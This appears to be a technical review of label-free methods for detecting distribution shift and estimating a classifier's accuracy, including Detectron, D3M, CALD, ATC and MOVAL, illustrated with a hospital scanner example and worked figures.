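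Randomly initialized last layers do not always differ enough from each other. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) warns that separate last layers on one frozen network can learn nearly the same function, since they share the features, the labels and the training objective. Training length may explain why they differ enough in some cases but not others. A linear last layer has no separate local optima, so long training gradually erases the effect of its starting weights, while light fine-tuning preserves some of it.

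### Shared mistakes

If two models classify inputs into two classes with the same error rate $e$, and both are wrong on a share $s$ of inputs, their disagreement rate is $2(e - s)$. This equals the error rate only when half of each model's errors are shared. In a normal week at the hospital, two classifiers with 100 errors each might share 50 of them, and they would then disagree on 100 of the 1,000 scans. If each makes 250 errors after the scanner change and they share 200, they still disagree on 100 scans. An alarm based on the disagreement rate would therefore miss the 15-point rise in the error rate.

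Labelled test data can show in advance how often ensemble members share wrong answers. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines the average wrong agreement as the share of comparisons between pairs of members in which both give the same wrong answer. Five models form 10 pairs, so three inputs give 30 comparisons. If 12 of these are shared wrong answers, the value is 0.4.

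Recent evidence on shared mistakes comes mainly from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same answer, especially if they share a developer or architecture. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, which suggests that better companion models won't necessarily make disagreement more informative.

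In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors, though including weaker models probably contributed. The results are more encouraging for using disagreement as an alarm. The best model was wrong on 9.5% of questions and all the models were wrong on only 1.6%, so at least one other model gave a different answer on more than four fifths of the best model's errors. But with that many models, at least one will often give a different answer when the best model is right, too.

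*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations overstate how alike the models are, because unpredictable events cause errors in every model's forecasts. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

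A second language model can also assess an answer without generating its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) measures how improbable the words of the first model's answer are according to the second model. This takes a single pass and is meant to catch errors the first model makes with high confidence, but a second model prone to the same error would also assign the wrong answer a high probability.

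### An ensemble or one larger model

An ensemble usually predicts better than any of its members, but a single larger network does too. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had the same Brier score, a measure of error in the predicted probabilities. Both scored 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. They improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

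Across many networks, ensembles lost about as much accuracy under shift as single models with the same source accuracy. This was also true with mixed architectures and with Monte Carlo dropout. Ensembles were also no better calibrated under shift than single models that were equally well calibrated on source data. This is compatible with the advantage that Ovadia and colleagues found for ensembles, because their comparison did not match models on source performance.

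A hospital that wants only better predictions can therefore choose an ensemble or a single larger network, whichever is cheaper. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a dependable way to improve a network, because training one large network to the same standard is not always easy. A single network also gives the hospital no second prediction to compare with the first. But disagreement between ensemble members may not give better warning than the larger network's own confidence, since the members differed by nearly the same amount on source and shifted images.

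### Choosing the members and the statistic

Five networks are a reasonable start, since Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit of ten from five. Adding more networks does little to reduce the chance variation that comes from having few scans. If the true disagreement rate is 10%, the measured rate in 1,000 independent scans typically varies by about one percentage point from week to week, so a rise to 13% would stand out but a rise to 11% would not.

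For networks trained from scratch, different starting weights and data orders usually create enough variety. For lightly fine-tuned models, the evidence favours random last layers or, better, companions built on different pretrained models. Before deployment, the hospital could use labelled scans from another site to measure how often, on average, the models agree on a wrong answer. If these shared errors account for nearly all of the increase in error at that site, the hospital needs different companions or a second model trained to disagree with the deployed one.

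The statistic should match the prediction that staff act on. If they use one deployed network, it should measure how often the other networks in the ensemble disagree with that one, because disagreement among the others may reflect only their own errors. If staff use the ensemble's average prediction, its total entropy captures uncertainty from both blurred and unfamiliar scans. Varshney and Torra (2023), in *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models*, fed an ensemble's entropy to a standard detector of changes over time, though their networks were very small.

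Disagreement rates also count near-ties. Two members that give cancer probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 disagree on the class, although their mutual information is only 0.0002. Mutual information is therefore most useful after an alarm, for finding the scans on which confident members contradict each other. The hospital should measure the normal level of whichever statistic it tracks on source scans held out from training, because networks that have fitted their training scans perfectly never disagree on them.

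## Training a second model to disagree with the deployed one

The networks in an ensemble disagree only where chance differences in training lead them to different answers. A hospital can instead train a second model to contradict the deployed classifier on as many new scans as possible while still diagnosing the source scans correctly. If this succeeds, the source data support the second model's answers about as well as the classifier's.

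A flexible model can always contradict some predictions, so the hospital needs a baseline. It gets one by running the same search on source scans the classifier has not seen. Suppose the second model contradicts 8% of those and 40% of the new scans. The gap suggests that the source data do little to determine the correct answers on the new scans, but the classifier could still be right.

### Detectron

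Ginsberg and colleagues turned this idea into a test called Detectron. For a batch of 50 new scans, it works as follows:

1. Split the labelled source data into a training set, a validation set and a reserve that the classifier has never seen.
2. Train a second model of the same type as the classifier on the training set and the 50 new scans together. The loss rewards correct labels on the training set and predictions other than the classifier's on the new scans.
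3. Stop early if the second model's accuracy on the validation set drops more than 5% below the classifier's.
4. Remove the new scans that the second model contradicts, and train another model to contradict the rest. Continue until there are five models or no scans left. The disagreement rate is the share of the 50 scans that at least one model contradicts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on 100 random batches of 50 scans from the reserve. The hospital can do this before deployment.
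6. Raise an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new scans is higher than on 95% of the reserve batches.

With $K$ classes, the loss on a new scan is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \ln p_c$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's prediction and $p_c$ is the probability that the second model gives to class $c$. Each new scan gets a weight of 1/51, or one divided by the batch size plus one. Contradicting all 50 scans is then worth 50/51, slightly less than getting one more training example right, so accuracy on source data comes first. That argument counts predictions, whereas the loss uses logarithms of probabilities, so the check in step 3 is still needed.

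The length of training matters too. In a test with 100 images, the gap in disagreement between shifted and source images was widest after about 50 training steps. With much longer training, the second models disagreed with the deployed model on nearly every image in both groups, and the gap closed.

Training for disagreement can greatly increase a test's power. With 50 tissue images from another hospital (Camelyon17), Detectron's power was 0.96, compared with 0.13 for a test based on disagreement within an ordinary deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10.1, the newly collected photographs, the figures were 0.83 and 0.74. As Ginsberg and colleagues added more models trained to disagree, the classifier's accuracy rose on the images that those models did not contradict, so the contradicted images contained more than their share of errors.

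A variant of Detectron averages the probabilities from the classifier and the second models, then compares the entropy of those averages on new and source inputs. It was usually at least as powerful as the disagreement test, but its result is harder to interpret than the share of scans on which the second models contradict the classifier. Both versions were tested only on shifts known to reduce accuracy, so the tests could not show whether Detectron also raises alarms for harmless shifts.

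### An upper limit on error

Rosenfeld and Garg use a second model to limit how high the classifier's error could be. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two models $h$ and $h'$ as their disagreement rate on deployment data minus their disagreement rate on source data:

$$\Delta(h,h') = D_t(h,h') - D_s(h,h')$$

Let $h$ be the deployed classifier and $y^*$ a perfect model that always gives the correct label. Disagreeing with a perfect model is the same as making an error, so the classifier's deployment error equals its source error plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. Nobody has the perfect model, but one can search for the second model $h'$ with the largest discrepancy and assume that $\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,h')$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

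$$\mathrm{error}_t(h) \le \mathrm{error}_s(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_s+4n_t)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_s n_t}}$$

Here $\hat\Delta$ is the discrepancy measured on $n_s$ source inputs and $n_t$ deployment inputs held out from the search, and the last term allows for chance variation in these samples.

Suppose the hospital measures the discrepancy on 1,000 source scans and 1,000 new ones, and the second model disagrees with the classifier on 4% of the source scans and 24% of the new ones. Adding the 20-point discrepancy to the source error of 10% gives 30%. With $\delta = 0.01$, the sample term adds 10.7 points, so the limit is about 41%. The true error in this invented example is 25%. With 10,000 scans of each kind, the sample term shrinks to 3.4 points.

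The assumption fails if the correct labels disagree with the classifier more than any second model in the search does. Rosenfeld and Garg searched only among linear functions of the network's features or of its logits. For networks trained in the usual ways, the bound based on features held for every shift but differed from the true error by 28 points on average. The bound based on logits differed by 15 points and failed for about 1% of shifts. Dropping the sample term from the logit bound reduced the difference to 8 points, but the bound then held for only 76% of shifts.

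An upper limit is better suited to reassuring staff than to raising an alarm. With 1,000 scans of each kind, the hospital's limit would be about 21% even in a normal week with no discrepancy. If the hospital tolerated an error rate of 20% and raised an alarm whenever the limit was higher, the alarm would go off in normal weeks. But a limit below 20% would be a good reason to keep using the classifier, provided the assumption holds.

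### A flaw in the training loss

If the search misses a way to contradict the classifier, the limit comes out too low and Detectron loses power. The search minimizes a smooth loss because it cannot directly maximize the number of contradicted scans, which changes in jumps as the model's weights change. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the losses from both earlier papers are inconsistent when there are more than two classes. This means that minimizing them can fail to give the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a second model of unlimited flexibility.

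Suppose there are five classes and an image is twice as common in deployment data as in source data. The best second model would contradict the classifier on this image, because doing so adds more to disagreement on deployment data than on source data. But if source and deployment data have equal weight, Ginsberg and colleagues' loss is lowest when the second model gives the classifier's class a probability of 1/3 and the other four classes 1/6 each. The classifier's class is still the most probable, so the two models agree. With five classes, this loss leads to disagreement only on images more than four times as common in deployment data as in source data. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the threshold is 1.6 times.

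Marchant and colleagues' replacement penalizes only the probability given to the classifier's class:

$$\ell = -\ln\bigl(1 - p_{f(x)}\bigr)$$

The best value for that probability is still 1/3 in the example, but now the remaining 2/3 can all go to one other class, which the second model then predicts. Marchant and colleagues give a proof that this loss is consistent for any number of classes, but the theorem seems to need a further condition. The loss is equally low if the 2/3 is spread evenly over the other four classes, in which case the two models agree again.

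In practice, it found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. Marchant and colleagues used it in Detectron to detect a change of hospitals in heart disease data with five levels of severity. The AUROC for separating shifted from unshifted batches rose from 0.82 to 0.91 for batches of 10 patients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for batches of 20. With 50 patients, both losses gave close to perfect separation. The losses are equivalent when there are only two classes, so the flaw does not affect Detectron's original results on tissue images, or on heart disease, where Ginsberg and colleagues used two classes.

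### D3M

Detectron needs the original training data and has to train new models for every batch. Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) to avoid both. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** Train the classifier with a Bayesian last layer, which gives a bell-shaped distribution of possible logits for each input. The deployed prediction $\bar y_i$ for input $i$ is the class with the highest average probability.
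2. **Calibrate.** Take a batch of $n$ held-out source inputs. For each input, draw logits at random from its distribution, convert them to probabilities, and draw a class at random from those probabilities. This produces one set of alternative predictions for the batch. Create $J$ = 5,000 such sets and record the highest disagreement rate between any set and the deployed predictions. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
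3. **Deploy.** Compute the same maximum for a batch of new inputs and compare it with the 1,000 recorded values.

If $\hat y_i^{(j)}$ is the prediction for input $i$ in set $j$, the maximum disagreement rate is

$$\phi = \max_{1 \le j \le J}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y_i^{(j)} \neq \bar y_i\bigr]$$

The alarm fires if $\phi$ for the new batch is at or above the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the recorded values. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that quantile is roughly the 900th smallest of the 1,000 values.

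Nguyen and colleagues draw classes at random because the alternative logits alone would mostly give the same predictions as the classifier. At a temperature of 1, which they used in every test except the one on tissue images, a random draw contradicts the deployed prediction with a probability of one minus that prediction's confidence. Because D3M draws separately for each input, the distribution of $\phi$ then depends only on the confidences in the batch.

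Suppose each of the hospital's 1,000 scans had a confidence of 0.93. A typical set would contradict the classifier on 7% of scans, and the set that contradicted it most, out of 5,000, would do so on about 10%. If confidence fell to 0.88, those figures would rise to 12% and 16%. D3M would easily detect this change, but it would probably miss errors that the classifier makes with its usual confidence.

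### Power with 10, 20 and 50 inputs

The table gives the power of each test with batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. In the heart disease data, the shift is from patients in Cleveland and Hungary to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach.

| Test | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.38 / 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.45 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.93 / 0.99 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.24 / 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
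| Detectron, entropy | 0.45 / 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 0.13 / 0.32 / 0.64 | 0.33 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.26 / 0.82 |

The comparison favors D3M. Nguyen and colleagues allowed it a false alarm rate of 10% per batch, but their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. They also counted only training runs in which D3M's measured false alarm rate on source data was below 10%, and they chose its settings partly for high power on the shifted data. A hospital could exclude runs with too many false alarms, but it could not tune the settings on a shift that has not happened yet. They left out Detectron's entropy variant, which had the highest power in eight of the nine results columns, counting ties, and trailed D3M by 0.05 in the other.

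D3M's results also varied widely between runs. With 50 heart disease patients, the standard deviation over ten runs was 0.33 around a mean of 0.69, so one training run might produce an alarm that catches nearly every shifted batch, while another might produce one that misses most of them. This variation nearly disappeared with batches of 200 inputs, where power was at least 0.99 on all three datasets and the standard deviation was at most 0.01. A hospital that reads 1,000 scans a week can collect batches of that size, so D3M's lower computing needs may matter more to it than Detectron's advantage on 20 scans.

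### Hospital records over time and by age

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days, using the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained the model on earlier records and applied it to successive half-years from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the other methods did. This is useful evidence because it comes from a real change over time that did little harm to performance.

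In the second test, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, and the test patients were gradually replaced with people over 85. Performance fell as the share of older patients grew, and all the methods detected the change. This change was much easier to detect. Age is one of the model's inputs, so simply checking patients' ages would have revealed it too, and the death rate was 7.8% in the older group compared with 0.8% in the younger one.

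### Contradicting models under harmless shifts

Amoukou and colleagues object that a second model can often contradict the classifier even when the classifier is still right. They illustrate this with a classifier that is correct everywhere, so its accuracy stays at 100% when the inputs move to a region with no source data. But another model can fit the source data equally well and classify the new inputs differently. Detectron finds such a model and raises a false alarm.

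They also tested Detectron on health-survey data, alongside their own sequential method. With batches of 2,000 or more, Detectron had a power of 0.96 to 0.98, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their method had a power of 0.40 to 0.74, and at most 4% of its alarms were false. Harmless shifts don't explain all of Detectron's false alarms. It fired in 1,126 of 1,700 trials with batches of 100 taken before any shift began. A test correctly calibrated at 5% would have fired in about 85, so something in the set-up probably broke the calibration.

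D3M's guarantee does not answer the objection. It covers an idealized two-class version that searches all models accurate on source data, and it assumes that each input's correct label never changes. It limits false alarms under "non-deteriorating" shifts, which Nguyen and colleagues define as shifts where no source-accurate model disagrees with the classifier more than on source data. The harmless shift in Amoukou and colleagues' drawing therefore counts as deteriorating, and the theorem on power guarantees that the idealized alarm will fire there with enough inputs.

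Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which disagreement implies a real rise in error, but it does not help either, because no real shift can meet it. Suppose a shift changes the frequency of any set of inputs by at most 20 percentage points. The condition then requires disagreement between two models to rise by at least 40 points. But the inputs on which the models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can rise by at most 20 points.

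The tested version of D3M may cope better with harmless shifts than the idealized one. It tracks confidence instead of searching every possible model, so it raises no alarm as long as the classifier remains as confident as before. This may explain the result on hospital records over time. A harmless shift also doesn't invalidate Rosenfeld and Garg's upper limit, though it can make the limit loose.

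*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALD, a newer method for tabular foundation models, which read labelled rows of a table and classify new rows without further training. CALD briefly retrains the last part of such a model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a fixed set of labelled source rows. These goals conflict more on ordinary batches than on shifted ones, so the loss on the labelled rows stays higher on ordinary batches. CALD therefore raises an alarm when that loss is unusually low.

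On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and gave the best trade-off on harmless ones. Its signal tracked a shift's harm more closely than its size. The theory behind CALD is weaker than these results. The detection theorem applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where it was checked. The limit on false alarms does not cover the main comparison either, because the learning rates were chosen using data known to be shifted.

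## Estimating accuracy from confidence scores

Detectron, D3M and CALD give yes-or-no results. Staff deciding whether to keep using a classifier might prefer a number, such as an estimate that its accuracy is now 82%. The estimators in this section compute this estimate from the deployed classifier's probabilities, without training another model. They need labelled source data to set up or check calibration. They also need an assumption about how confidence relates to accuracy after the shift, because the data alone do not determine accuracy.

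### Three estimates for the new scanner

The simplest estimate is average confidence, the mean confidence over a batch of new inputs. At the hospital it gives 88%. If the classifier is calibrated on the new scans, the estimate is correct on average and approaches the true accuracy as the batch grows. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with more complex estimators on synthetic data under covariate shift. Average confidence outperformed them in many cases, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

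The hospital already knows that its classifier was overconfident on source scans, with a mean confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 90%. Difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for this by subtracting the fall in mean confidence from the source accuracy:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_t = \mathrm{acc}_s - (\mathrm{conf}_s - \mathrm{conf}_t)$$

Here $s$ stands for source data and $t$ for deployment data. The estimated accuracy is 90 − (93 − 88) = 85%. Garg and colleagues print the formula for error instead of accuracy but don't reverse the sign of the confidence terms. As printed, their formula would give the hospital an estimated error of 5%, half the error on source data, even though confidence fell.

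DoC is correct if accuracy falls by one point for each point of confidence lost, but at the hospital it fell by three. To allow for other ratios, the original version of the method fits a regression on labeled, shifted datasets to convert lost confidence into lost accuracy. If the hospital had found a ratio of 0.6 points of confidence per point of accuracy on corrupted scans, it would convert the 5-point fall in confidence into an 8.3-point loss of accuracy and estimate an accuracy of 81.7%. This estimate is closer to the true accuracy but still too high, because the ratio for the new scanner is one third.

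Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed, counts inputs instead of averaging confidences:

1. Score the labelled source scans that were held out from training. The score can be confidence or negative entropy, so that a high score means a decided prediction.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of source scores below it equals the source error rate.
3. Report the share of new scores below the same threshold as the new error rate.

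Suppose the hospital uses confidence after temperature scaling. The model's error on the source data is 10%, and 10% of the source scores lie below 0.70, so the threshold is 0.70. Of the new scores, 18% lie below it.

| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated accuracy | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | mean confidence on new scans | 88% | 13 points |
| Difference of confidences | 90 − (93 − 88) | 85% | 10 points |
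| ATC | 100 − 18 | 82% | 7 points |

The true accuracy is 75%.

After temperature scaling, average confidence and DoC give nearly the same accuracy estimate. With two classes and a confidence of 0.93 on every source scan, a temperature of 1.18 would lower that confidence to the source accuracy of 0.90. The same temperature would lower a confidence of 0.88 on the new scans to 0.84, close to DoC's estimate of 0.85. Temperature scaling has no effect on ATC when there are two classes, because the scans keep the same order of confidence and the threshold shifts with their scores.

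### When ATC's mistakes cancel

ATC treats every prediction below the threshold as wrong and every prediction above it as right. Many of these judgments are mistaken, but its error count is still correct if as many wrong predictions fall above the threshold as correct ones fall below it. ATC sets the threshold so that these two numbers are equal on source data. Suppose that 60 of the hospital's 100 errors in a normal week score below 0.70, along with 40 correct readings. The 40 errors above the threshold cancel out the 40 correct readings below it. After the scanner change, suppose 130 of the 250 errors score below the threshold, along with 50 correct readings. The 120 errors above the threshold outnumber the 50 correct readings below it by 70, which is the 7-point overestimate.

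Garg and colleagues analysed a simple model in which the balance holds under a large shift. Each input has a reliable feature, which always points to the correct class, and a shortcut, which usually does, and a linear classifier relies on both. For example, suppose the reliable feature's strength is spread evenly between 1 and 5, and the shortcut adds 2 when it points to the correct class and subtracts 2 when it does not. The classifier is right if the sum is positive, and it is more confident the further the sum is from zero.

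- When the shortcut is right, the sum lies between 3 and 7, so the classifier is always correct and confident.
- When the shortcut is misleading, the sum lies between −1 and 3. The classifier is wrong on the quarter of these inputs whose strength is below 2.

If the shortcut misleads on 20% of source inputs, the source error is 5%. ATC then puts its threshold at a distance of 0.5 from zero, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.62. The inputs below the threshold are the misleading ones with strengths between 1.5 and 2.5, which are a quarter of the misleading inputs and so 5% of all source inputs. The classifier gets half of them right, and these exactly offset the errors at strengths between 1 and 1.5, which ATC misses because their confidence is above the threshold.

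Now suppose the shortcut misleads on 60% of deployment inputs. The error and the share of inputs below the threshold both triple to 15%. ATC's estimate is exact because the shift changed how many inputs have a misleading shortcut but did not change the distribution of strengths.

The estimate becomes biased if the strengths change too, for example if they now run only from 1 to 2.25. Among inputs with a misleading shortcut, the classifier is then wrong on 80%, but only 60% score below the old threshold. If the shortcut misleads on 60% of all inputs, the true accuracy is 52% and ATC gives 64%. Garg and colleagues attribute this bias to shrinking the range of the reliable feature, though a mild reduction is harmless in this example. With strengths from 1 to 3, half of the misleading inputs are errors and half score below the threshold, so ATC remains exact. The bias appears once the shrinkage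 removes low-confidence correct predictions that had offset confident errors.

In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) built a similar shortcut into real chest X-rays. They added two white bars to images, mostly those of patients with fluid around the lungs, and trained a network on a set in which 80% of images followed this pattern. They then raised the share of test images that broke the pattern. All the estimates fell as performance fell but remained too high, though ATC came closest. When they made the pattern more common in the test images than in training, the estimates were too low.

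### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy can be a poor summary when one class is rare. If 2% of patients have a disease, a classifier that never predicts it is 98% accurate. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall, or sensitivity, is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, estimate all of these for two-class models by a method called confidence-based performance estimation. It treats the model's probability of disease, $S_i$, as the actual chance that patient $i$ is ill:

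- The expected number of true positives is the sum of $S_i$ over the positive predictions. The other positive predictions are false positives.
- The expected number of false negatives is the sum of $S_i$ over the negative predictions. The other negative predictions are true negatives.

Suppose the hospital's classifier has two classes, "disease" and "no disease". After the scanner change, it predicts "disease" on 200 scans, with a mean disease probability of 0.80, and "no disease" on 800 scans, with a mean disease probability of 0.10. The table compares the estimates with one set of true counts that gives an accuracy of 75%.

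| | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 200 × 0.80 = 160 | 110 |
| False positives | 40 | 90 |
| False negatives | 800 × 0.10 = 80 | 160 |
| True negatives | 720 | 640 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 75% |
| Precision | 80% | 55% |
| Recall | 67% | 41% |
| F1 | 73% | 47% |

The accuracy estimate equals average confidence and is 13 points too high. The estimates of precision, recall and F1 are about 25 points too high because these metrics don't count true negatives, which make up most of the correct predictions.

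The method also gives a confidence interval. If predictions are correct independently of one another, each with a known probability, the number of correct predictions follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads from coins with different biases. For recall and F1, Kivimäki and colleagues add up the probabilities of all combinations of true positives and false negatives that give the same value. At the hospital, the standard deviation of the number of correct readings is at most about 10, so the 95% interval for accuracy is no wider than roughly 86% to 90%. The true accuracy of 75% is far outside it. The interval accounts for chance variation in a batch's labels but not for errors in the probabilities, so a larger batch would make it narrower without bringing it closer to the true accuracy.

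On chest X-rays, the method's estimates of precision and F1 were badly wrong. Flühmann and colleagues trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three public collections and tested them on the other two. Every estimator was within about a point of the true accuracy on held-out data from the same collection, but off by about 5 points on average on data from the other two. For metrics other than accuracy, a version of ATC with separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions gave the best results. It estimates precision from the threshold for positive predictions. But all the estimators performed poorly when the researchers varied the share of patients with the condition from 5% to 95%.

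These estimates depend on calibration, so one remedy is to keep it up to date. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies the averaging separately to each verdict of a safety classifier and refits the calibration periodically. Between refits, the guarantee holds "within calibration, not through drift". Solozobov likewise notes that checking calibration requires labels at intervals. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the calibration to the new inputs without labels. The method is meant for two-class models on tabular data. Kivimäki (2025) presents tests on census data in which it gave the best estimates of accuracy, F1 and AUROC among the methods compared. Its guarantee does not cover concept shift or inputs outside the range of the source data, such as those a new scanner may well produce.

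### The 2022 tests of ATC

Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on shifts that varied widely in severity. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for DenseNet-121 networks temperature-scaled on source data. ATC uses negative entropy as its score.

| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs and sketches | 6.02 | 5.76 | 0.80 |
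| ImageNet, corruption | 8.51 | 7.90 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10, corruption | 11.91 | 11.08 | 3.87 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.72 |
| Nonliving-26, same subtypes | 16.14 | 15.58 | 10.26 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.11 | 25.73 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.87 | 29.31 | 18.26 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three in every row. In the first row, it was accurate enough to replace a small labelled sample, but its error in the last row was more than 20 times as large. Most of the test sets in the bottom three rows were also corrupted, so the new subtypes account for only part of the error there. Still, moving from the same subtypes to new ones raised ATC's error on Nonliving-26 by 8 points.

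Temperature scaling cut the error of average confidence on the first row from 18.13 to 6.02, but it did not always help ATC. On corrupted ImageNet images, it raised the error of ATC's entropy version from 2.61 to 4.89, while the confidence version had an error of 2.53 after scaling. Knowing which version to use would have required labels for the shifted images.

The tests also show the limits of fitting a conversion from lost confidence to lost accuracy. On Living-17, Garg and colleagues fitted a regression for DoC on shifted images of familiar subtypes and applied it to new ones. This reduced DoC's error from 24.41 to 13.26 points, but ATC had an error of 10.22 without any fitting. DoC's remaining error is consistent with Su and colleagues' finding that confidence responds less to new subtypes than to corruption.

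### Calibrating each class separately

A classifier trained on mostly healthy patients is unlikely to make errors evenly across classes. Such models tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one, and a single temperature or threshold cannot correct both.

Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 source scans. It predicts "no disease" for 900 of them, with a mean confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 92%, and "disease" for the other 100, with a mean confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 85%. Overall, mean confidence is only 1.2 points higher than accuracy, because underconfidence in the "disease" predictions partly offsets overconfidence in the "no disease" predictions. If the classifier later predicts each class 500 times with the same mean confidences, overall mean confidence is 82.5%, and subtracting 1.2 points gives an estimated accuracy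 of 81.3%. Correcting each predicted class by its own gap gives 88.5%, which is right as long as the accuracy for each predicted class has not changed.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into a tool called MOVAL. It fits a separate temperature, offset or ATC threshold for each predicted class, so that the estimate for that class matches its true value on source data. It can use entropy, energy or a score based on the sum of squared probabilities instead of confidence. Its ensemble version averages the calibrated probabilities from three such estimators.

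MOVAL also covers segmentation, where a model assigns a class to each pixel of an image, for example to outline a brain lesion. Accuracy is useless there because nearly every pixel is background. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues instead estimate F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and the true outline:

$$\widehat{F1} = \frac{2\sum_{i \in \text{predicted lesion}} p_i}{n_{\text{predicted}} + \sum_{i} p_i}$$

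Here $p_i$ is the calibrated probability that pixel $i$ belongs to the lesion, and the sum in the denominator runs over all pixels. If the model outlines 100 pixels with a mean probability of 0.8 and gives the other 900 a mean probability of 0.02, the estimate is 160/(100 + 80 + 18), or 0.81.

They tested the tool on six tasks and 6,572 test settings. Two of the tasks use versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some classes are 100 times rarer than others. The other four use images of skin lesions and scans of the heart, prostate and brain. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points.

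| Task and metric | Best existing method | MOVAL ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 4.86 | 3.09 |
| Classification, AUROC | 10.33 | 8.08 |
| Classification, F1 | 20.63 | 14.81 |
| Classification, recall | 19.37 | 15.84 |
| Classification, precision | 27.32 | 24.10 |
| Heart segmentation, F1 | 7.05 | 3.44 |
| Prostate and brain segmentation, F1 | 16.13 | 7.74 |

The error for segmentation F1 roughly halved, and accuracy estimates improved by more than a third. Estimates of classification F1, recall and precision are still too rough to act on. With a typical error of 15 points, a model with an estimated F1 of 70% could work well or hardly work.

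Much of the improvement in accuracy estimates comes from treating classes separately. Class-wise ATC on temperature-scaled confidence, a single estimator, had errors of 2.8 points on CIFAR-10, 2.2 on CIFAR-100 and 4.7 on skin lesions, compared with 2.8, 2.5 and 3.9 for the ensemble. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues also used different combinations of estimators for different tasks and metrics, and a hospital would have to choose its combination before it had labels from the shifted data.

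The evidence is less varied than the number of settings suggests. Of the 197 classification shifts, 190 were simulated corruptions of CIFAR images and seven were collections of skin lesion images from other institutions. These seven most closely match a hospital's situation, and the average error of 3.9 points on them is encouraging.

Class-wise calibration is less effective when class frequencies change drastically. In one test, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues kept only the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10, and class-wise calibration reduced the average error of the accuracy estimates only from 27.0 to 21.7 points. Every prediction of one of the other eight classes was wrong, whatever its confidence, and calibration on source data could not have accounted for that.

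MOVAL needs about 60 labelled source examples per class, 12 image slices for two-dimensional segmentation, or six volumes for three-dimensional segmentation. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed it for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, and advise against relying on it when the patient population or labelling rules have changed. They recommend a manual review when the estimate drops below the acceptable level, when different scores give very different estimates, or when the predicted class frequencies differ substantially from those in the source data.

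### How predictions are spread over the classes

A distribution shift can make a network assign most inputs to a few classes with high confidence. The confidence estimators above miss this because they measure only how confident each prediction is. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) therefore also measure dispersity, or how evenly the predictions are spread across the classes.

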